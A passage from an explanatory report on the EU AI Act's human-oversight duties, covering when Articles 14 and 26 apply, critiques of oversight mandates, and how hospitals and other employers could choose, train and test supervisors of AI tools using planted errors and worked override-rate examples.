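The weaker wording shouldn't lower the standard for overseers, because the disclaimer covers only the obligation in Article 4. Under Article 26, the people a deployer assigns to oversight must have the necessary competence. A company that sent an overseer on a course might satisfy Article 4 but still breach Article 26 if she learnt nothing from it.

### When the rules apply, and to which systems

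The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The amendment postponed Articles 14 and 26, which would otherwise have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
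| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems covers every unit of the same type and model. A private hospital could buy a scan-reading tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the provider had first sold that model in 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Providers of medical AI update their products often, so many products will probably lose the exemption, but how soon depends on which changes regulators count as significant.

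The requirements for medical devices may also be reduced. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it may then limit how certain articles of the Act apply to those products. These include Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital would still have to assign a competent overseer.

Lawmakers justified the delay partly by the late arrival of standards and guidance. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and regulators presume that a product that follows one meets the requirements it covers. A standard on human oversight could therefore make Article 14 more concrete. It would do less for Article 26, which governs the deployer's staff, unless it required providers to state in their instructions what an overseer needs to know. Providers would then largely set the level of competence. They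 might set it low to make the product easier to sell, or high so that they could blame the deployer when something went wrong.

The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, and these could explain what "necessary competence" means. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines cover how to determine whether a system is high-risk. Andreas Bauer, the founder of a compliance firm, reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that under this draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer can't overturn its output in practice. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has its own guidance on Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*.

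### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

The best-known objection to such rules predates the Act and comes from Ben Green of the University of Michigan. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed algorithms by giving the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

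Suppose a welfare office wants to buy an inaccurate program that scores claimants for fraud. When critics object, the office replies that a caseworker will review every score. If she then has 200 cases a day and approves nearly every score, her review barely changes the outcomes, but the office has used it to answer an objection that might have stopped the purchase.

Besides human oversight, the Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards on accuracy, data quality and risk management, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those requirements are met. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports experts' view that oversight is not a catch-all. The additional requirements weaken Green's objection, since an inaccurate fraud program should fail to meet them. The objection still applies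 to a system that is accurate overall but makes rare, serious errors that its overseer is supposed to catch.

A stronger reply is that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. Read strictly, that would make it illegal to sell a high-risk system that nobody can effectively oversee, which is close to what Green wants. But to enforce this reading, regulators would have to ask for evidence that people catch the system's errors, and neither article expressly requires such evidence.

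Without such a demand, companies will tend to offer whatever evidence is easiest to produce. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes firms that point to an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned a competent overseer. Bauer considers even training records a poor proxy for competence, because they show that training took place, not that anyone can catch an error. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, even though clinicians like these would look well qualified in a personnel file.

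Isabella Banks argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* (2026) that professionals develop and maintain their expertise by working with others, and that a confident AI may discourage them from asking colleagues for advice. If she is right, a deployer can't establish a person's competence by assessing them in isolation. A radiologist who could once consult a colleague may oversee an AI tool less well when she works night shifts alone, even though her qualifications haven't changed. The "support" that Article 26 requires could include access to colleagues.

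### Who takes the blame

Naming an overseer also creates someone to blame. After the F/A-18 was shot down, for example, an Army board wanted the tactical director reprimanded. IAPP notes that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider could therefore shift blame to the overseer by listing more precautions than anyone could follow on a normal working day.

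The Act places its duties on organisations, and an employee who oversees a system for her employer is not a deployer. But her employer can still discipline her, and a patient can still sue her where national law allows. In February 2025, the EU dropped a planned directive on AI liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised product liability directive that makes it easier to bring claims against manufacturers, partly by letting courts presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. That should move some of the blame back to the provider, but it does little about employers that give their overseers too many cases.

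### Testing oversight before deployment

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The Act lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them, and the 2026 amendment extended that option to AI in regulated products. A provider could use such a trial to measure how many of the system's errors typical overseers catch. But the Act doesn't require these trials, and a provider has little reason to look for evidence that its customers' staff can't oversee its product.

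Bauer proposes that a firm selling AI-produced expert work with a human backup promise to pay compensation, possibly more than the client's loss, if the backup fails. Making this promise would be a sign of real ability, because a firm that knew its experts had stopped checking would find it expensive. His model is theoretical, and its main values are not estimated from data. The promise also works only if the client can prove the failure, the firm can afford to pay and courts will enforce the sum. A more basic problem for critical tasks is that the payment comes after somebody has been hurt.

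Bauer also thinks a regulator can verify an overseer's ability no better than a client can, which seems too pessimistic. The mammography experiments measured this ability directly by including wrong advice, and a regulator could ask for the same kind of test.

### What a hospital could prove

Suppose a hospital introduces a new version of the head-scan tool in 2029, changed enough for the Act to apply, and assigns a radiologist to oversee it. The hospital could offer some evidence that it meets each part of Article 26.

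| Requirement | What the hospital could show | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Her specialist registration and the number of head scans she reads | Whether she notices when this tool is wrong |
| Training | Attendance at the provider's course and a passed quiz on the tool's limits | Whether she uses what she learnt at the end of a long shift |
| Authority | A written rule that she may overrule or stop the tool | Whether she would do so when it delays other patients |
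| Support | Protected reading time and an engineer on call | Whether the time is enough on a busy night |

A commentary published by Mondaq distinguishes between a written control, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked. Most of the hospital's documents are written controls. To show that oversight worked in a particular case, the hospital would need to know what the radiologist saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted forum Futurium, raises the question of whether a hospital could still establish, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, which version of the model she was using and what confidence score it displayed. The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but a patient might bring a claim much later.

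The hospital could also test her on 400 old scans with known diagnoses, including 50 that the tool got wrong. Suppose she corrects 40 of those 50 and wrongly overturns 7 of the other 350. Her detection rate is 80% and her false override rate is 2%, so if all errors are equally serious, her changes improve the results of any tool that is less than about 97.6% accurate. But with so few scans, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 66% to 90%, and her false override rate from 0.8% to 4%. At the worse end of both ranges, that 97.6% limit falls to about 94%. If the tool is 96% accurate, the hospital can't be confident that she improves its accuracy.

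If a missed bleed does twenty times the harm of an unnecessary second look, her oversight is worth having even at the worse end of both ranges. This conclusion applies only to overrides that lead to second looks, so the hospital should separately report any correct warnings she dismissed.

Even a good result would apply only to the conditions of the test, in which the tool was wrong on one scan in eight and she knew that someone was checking her. In routine work, the tool would be wrong less often, and she might miss an error without anyone noticing. To assess her routine work, the hospital would have to compare a sample of her cases with the patients' later diagnoses. It would also have to repeat the test after any update that changed which bleeds the tool misses. Article 26 does not expressly require the hospital to run even the first test.

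## How to set the level of specialisation for a supervising role

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't define competence, so each employer has to decide how specialised its overseers must be. Employers can start with the dozens of experiments that have compared people, AI systems and the two together. However, these experiments usually report overall accuracy, which doesn't show how many of the AI's errors people caught.

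### When people improve on the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, a person and an AI together scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The AI usually helped the person, but an employer who cared only about the score would have done better to let the stronger of the two work alone.

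The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, working together improved on people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, working together was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers.

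A possible explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer. If so, that is a strong argument for giving supervisors domain expertise. However, they need to be highly skilled relative to the machine, and machines have improved a lot since the last of these experiments in 2023. The type of participant made no significant difference to the results, which suggests that job title is a poor guide to who has enough expertise.

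In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. The results therefore apply better to a radiologist than to a Patriot crew in automatic mode. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that adding a clinician did not always improve on the language model alone.

The pooled result may underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same 74 papers. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, person and AI together averaged 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two working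 alone, compared with 0.17 below without feedback.

The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Only the last of these four averages, 0.31 below, is clearly different from zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so another difference between the studies may explain the pattern. Still, people who can't check an explanation against the outcome have little chance to learn when the AI is wrong.

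### Why a larger gain doesn't make a better supervisor

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, two found larger gains for experts, and six found larger gains for non-experts. (These add up to 17, but the paper's discussion gives 16.) The nine include the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues and the chest X-ray study by Yu and colleagues.

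In the six, AI helps novices more, but novices also start from a lower level, so their larger gains don't show an employer that they would make good supervisors.

In an invented example, a tool reads 85% of scans correctly, and a novice and an expert each overturn 3% of its correct answers. The novice reads 60% of scans correctly alone and catches 10% of the tool's errors. With the tool she reaches 84%, a gain of 24 points. The expert reads 82% correctly alone and catches half of the tool's errors, so with the tool she reaches 90%, a gain of 8 points. The novice gains three times as much, mostly by accepting the tool's answers, but she misses 90% of its errors and her results are slightly worse than the tool's own.

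Experts seem to resist wrong advice better, as two studies in the review found, but they may also resist good advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. Dermatologists who were right at first kept their answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, but those who were wrong at first switched only 10% of the time when the AI was right. Accuracy rose by just one percentage point with AI advice, and more experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

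These dermatologists mostly stuck to their first answer, so they would look like excellent supervisors if judged only by how often they rejected wrong advice.

### Reviewing together or in turn

The order of work also seems to matter. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care, probably the review that Medical Economics cited. The meta-analysis found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in a sequential hand-off. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better if they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment.

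Both findings concern overall performance, so they don't necessarily contradict the common advice to form a view first. If the AI is the better reader, any arrangement that makes clinicians rely on it more can raise their average performance, even if they become worse at catching its errors. A hospital that wants a person mainly as a safeguard needs separate results for the cases the AI got wrong.

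### The nine cases compared

The table below gives a rough comparison, since most rows cover several different jobs.

| Case | Time to act | How visible errors are | Independent check | Cost of a wrong override | Chances to practise | Qualification required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | One minute (Tornado) to four (Vincennes) | Poor: a plausible label or a misread number | Identification signals and headquarters, if both work | A missile gets through, or an airliner is lost | Frequent drills, few realistic errors | The service's own training |
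| Airline pilots | Seconds to minutes | Mixed: alarms can mislead | Second pilot, other instruments | Possible loss of the aircraft | Simulator, usually twice a year | Licence and type rating |
| Reactor operators | Minutes to hours | Mixed: gauges can mislead | Other instruments, engineering adviser | Possible core damage | Simulator every year | Licence for one plant, or a general licence at self-reliant plants |
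| Driverless vehicles | Seconds, or longer if the car stops safely | Good if the car asks for help, otherwise poor | The car's own safety check | Usually delay | Daily, but the cases change | Engineering qualification in Germany, company's choice in the US |
| Medical images | About a minute per mammogram | Fair: the reader can look again | Second reader, later biopsy | Missed cancer or needless recall | Many images, few cancers | Specialist doctor |
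| Language models' diagnoses | Minutes to hours | Poor: a missing question leaves no mark | The patient's answers, examination, tests | Wrong treatment or an extra test | Daily, if they still diagnose unaided | Physician in most trials |
| Software agents | Seconds per command, hours per review | Mixed: tests expose some faults | Tests, compiler, second reviewer | Usually extra work | Daily, if they still write code | Employer's choice |
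| Answers beyond the supervisor's knowledge | Hours to months | Very poor | Formal proof, verified quotations | A sound answer rejected | Few, because known answers are scarce | No general standard |
| Face recognition under the AI Act | Depends on the use | Poor for lookalikes | Second person, with exceptions | A true match rejected | Not specified | "Necessary competence", undefined |

The qualifications required of supervisors don't closely match how hard errors are to see. Pilots and reactor operators need the most specific licences, even though they have simulators and several instruments to compare. Errors are hardest to see in a language model's diagnosis or an AI's research paper, yet nobody certifies people's skill at finding them.

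Time limits how much expertise a supervisor can use. If she has one minute, she can act only on what she remembers or sees on the screen, so knowing the system and having a clear display may help her more than being able to work through a difficult problem. With several hours, even a generalist can call a specialist or run a test.

A separate check reduces how much one person has to know, but only if its failures are independent of the machine's. When a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, neither of the battery's checks was working properly.

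### Start with the interventions

The reactor rules set out what operators must do and base the training on that. The same approach works for a new AI system. For example, a hypothetical hospital uses the head-scan tool at night, with an emergency doctor on site and a radiologist on call at home. Before choosing who will supervise the tool, the hospital lists the points at which safety depends on a person.

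| What someone must do | What it mainly requires | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the tool has stopped, and have scans read without it | System knowledge | Emergency doctor |
| Recognise a scan that the tool handles badly, such as a blurred one | System knowledge | Emergency doctor |
| Find a bleed that the tool missed | Domain expertise and oversight skill | Radiologist |
| Dismiss a false warning | Domain expertise and oversight skill | Radiologist |
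| Notice that warnings have become rarer over several months | System knowledge and statistics | Engineer |
| Suspend the tool | Oversight skill and authority | Anyone on shift |

For each item, the hospital should also say what would prompt the person to act. Gaube and colleagues assess monitoring by asking whether the right information is available, whether the person can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether she can act and whether a workable action exists at that moment.

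These questions identify which problems a more specialised supervisor could solve. If the screen shows an old result as though it were new, a professor of radiology will be misled as easily as a junior doctor, so the hospital has to change the screen. If a junior doctor can see the bright rim on the scan but doesn't know what it means, the hospital needs a radiologist.

### Divide the work between front-line staff and specialists

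If the radiologist can't read every scan promptly, the hospital needs fixed rules for which ones the emergency doctor refers. If she referred only the scans that worried her, she would leave out those with bleeds she is unable to see. One rule could be that a radiologist must read any scan from a patient who takes blood thinners or is becoming drowsier, whatever the tool reports. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit thresholds for when to defer to the other team member and when to override, as a design principle, but does not test particular thresholds.

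A specialist on call is useful only if she can answer before harm occurs. The hospital should measure how long it takes to get an answer from her at the busiest hour, including the time she needs to understand the case. If an answer takes 40 minutes and the patient can wait only 20, front-line staff need the specialist skill themselves.

Clear instructions matter even for experts. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, in effect redoing the grading, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others checked selectively, for example by concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. Among other things, participants wanted to know exactly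 what their role was. An employer can specify a selective approach in advance instead of leaving each person to find one.

### Set the workload and authority

The employer can calculate from the task how much time the supervisor needs. If a careful check takes six minutes, 400 scans take 40 hours. A radiologist with only 20 hours will either check half of them carefully or spend three minutes on each, and the hospital should decide which before she falls behind and has to choose herself.

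Supervisors need the authority to carry out every intervention on the list. If anyone on shift may suspend the tool, the emergency doctor needs a control that works at 3 a.m. without a manager's password, and a way to have scans read afterwards. She also needs to know her employer will accept the delay. Faas and colleagues cite a framework in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own actions (she isn't exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. A hospital that rewards doctors for clearing scans quickly undermines that intention, even if it trains them well.

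### Train people on realistic failures

Training should include errors that look like good work, because people learn little about hard-to-spot errors from obvious ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct results, visible failures or silent defects. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only general checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and others found the evidence but misinterpreted it.

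Telling people to be careful would not fix any of these failings. Someone who makes only general checks needs to learn which check reveals which fault, while someone who misreads the evidence needs more domain expertise or practice at interpreting it. For example, a radiologist could work through old cases in which the head-scan tool missed small bleeds near the skull, marking what she sees before learning the answer.

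The training cases should also include many correct outputs that look doubtful. A course with only the tool's errors rewards people for rejecting everything, so it could lead them to override more correct outputs as well as catch more errors. Each case should end with the true answer, as Berger and colleagues' work suggests, and trainees should know that the course contains far more errors than ordinary work.

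### Test with planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments as ways of assessing oversight. A checklist can easily show that someone attended a course and has a stop button. An experiment can measure whether that person detects errors and overrides them correctly, but it takes time and expertise in research methods, and its result may not apply elsewhere. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. For a critical task, the experiment should probably be run from the start.

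Airport security already does something similar on a large scale. Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or bombs into the X-ray images of real luggage. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was planted, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. If the planted images look fake, screeners might learn to recognise the fakes instead of real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that some do look unrealistic, which could make them less effective.

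Immediate feedback also eases Bainbridge's worry about artificial failures, since screeners soon learn which failures were planted. But a planted error in an AI's report is more dangerous than a planted picture of a gun, because somebody might act on it. The hospital should therefore use old scans under invented names, make sure no planted report can enter a real patient's record, and reveal each planted report as soon as the radiologist has answered.

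*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a way to test AI's judgment in science, and two of its ideas also suit tests of people. The first is to establish the right answer independently and then introduce a single known error, so that what the person should have found is beyond dispute. The second is to compare results from a neutral request with results from an explicit request to look for errors. A radiologist who catches 80% of errors when told to audit the tool but 50% in ordinary work has enough domain expertise. The problem is her working conditions or habits, so another radiology course is unlikely to help.

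### Retest after changes

A good test result may no longer hold if the provider updates the tool, the patients change, the workload rises or the supervisor loses practice. Research provides little guidance on how long a result stays valid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on single tasks. The hospital could reasonably repeat the test after every significant update and at least once a year, as aviation and nuclear regulators do.

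Between tests, a hospital can learn from the errors that reach patients or nearly do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for a sample of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how serious any defects were and how long they took to discover. A hospital could keep the same record for scans. If reviewed scans contain as many serious errors as similar unreviewed scans, the review isn't working. If errors take longer to discover each year, people may be relying on the tool more.

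### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's tool reads 400 scans a month and gets 388 (97%) right and 12 wrong. A radiologist reviews every scan and corrects half of the errors, or six. If she also wrongly overturns 1% of the tool's correct readings, she adds about four errors, for a net gain of about two correct readings. At 2%, she adds about eight errors, for a net loss of about two. She breaks even at a false override rate of about 1.5%.

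One month of scans isn't enough to tell which side of the break-even point she is on. If she overturns four of 388 right answers, her true rate of overturning right answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%. Even if the hospital knew her detection rate exactly, it would need to follow up about 2,000 right answers, or five months of scans, to be fairly confident that a reviewer with a rate of 1% is below the break-even point.

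The next table shows several ways to change the arrangement. All the figures are invented. In every row except the first, each reviewer starts with a false override rate of 2%.

| Arrangement | Scans the first radiologist reviews | Errors corrected | Errors added | Net change in correct scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist, 1% false overrides | 400 | 6.0 | 3.9 | +2.1 |
| One radiologist, 2% false overrides | 400 | 6.0 | 7.8 | −1.8 |
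| Training raises detection to 70% | 400 | 8.4 | 7.8 | +0.6 |
| Same training also raises false overrides to 3% | 400 | 8.4 | 11.6 | −3.2 |
| Second radiologist reads everything, either may overrule the tool | 400 | 9.0 | 15.4 | −6.4 |
| Second radiologist checks only proposed overrides | 400 | 5.4 | 1.9 | +3.5 |
| Tool refers its 60 least certain scans | 60 | 4.5 | 1.0 | +3.5 |

Training helps if it makes a radiologist better at telling the AI's correct readings from its wrong ones. If it mostly makes her more suspicious of the AI, she catches more errors but does more harm overall, because she also rejects more correct readings.

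If the two radiologists err independently, adding a second one who reads every scan gives the worst result, because together they catch more errors but also raise more mistaken objections. Having her check only the 14 or so scans on which the first radiologist wants to overrule the tool works better. In the table, she approves 90% of the correct overrides and stops 75% of the mistaken ones. She cannot correct the six errors that her colleague missed.

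Selective referral achieves the same net gain with far less work, but only if the tool reports low confidence on the scans it gets wrong. The table assumes that the 60 scans the tool refers contain nine of its 12 errors. If the tool referred 60 scans at random, they would contain about two errors, and the radiologist would add slightly more errors than she corrected. Even if the table's assumption holds, nobody reviews the other 340 scans, which contain three errors. The hospital could have the radiologist read a random sample of those scans to check whether the tool is making errors with high confidence.

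The ranking changes if a missed bleed again counts as twenty times as harmful as a needless second look. If the only errors the radiologists correct are missed bleeds, and the only errors they introduce are needless second looks, the arrangement that looked worst becomes the best, because it catches nine missed bleeds and adds about 15 needless second looks. Wrongly dismissing the tool's warnings is the more harmful kind of override, so the hospital could let either radiologist raise an alarm alone but require both to agree before dismissing a warning.

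### When to redesign or withdraw the system

If the test shows that no available supervisor is good enough, the hospital should compare the team with the tool alone and with radiologists working without it. If the team does worse than the tool, and the tool's results are safe enough, the hospital can stop having radiologists review every scan and keep them for referrals, sample checks and breakdowns. If radiologists do better without the tool, there is no clinical reason to use it, although it might still save time.

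If none of the three is safe enough, the hospital has to change the task. It could limit the tool to patients for whom it is most accurate, have it refer more scans, or let it prioritise scans for radiologists but not clear any. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee restricts an AI tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for conditions in which it has performed badly and reports the problem to the vendor. Each redesign creates a new supervising role, so the hospital has to review its list of interventions and test people again.

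Some failures can be predicted without calculation. If a supervisor has 20 seconds to act but needs 30 to understand the problem, a more senior person with the same screen will probably fail too. If the designer can provide neither an earlier warning nor an automatic response, Bainbridge's advice not to build the plant also applies to any other system whose errors could kill someone.

Qian advises organisations to define stopping rules before they expand the use of a model. This is sensible because a hospital that has reorganised its night shift around a tool will find it hard to judge the tool's failures impartially. The rules could name a minimum detection rate, a maximum false override rate and the person who must suspend the tool if test results fall outside either limit. They also need to cover how work will continue after a suspension. If the radiologists have stopped reading scans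 unaided, the hospital may be unable to withdraw the tool safely, so it should keep some unaided reading in their normal schedule from the start.
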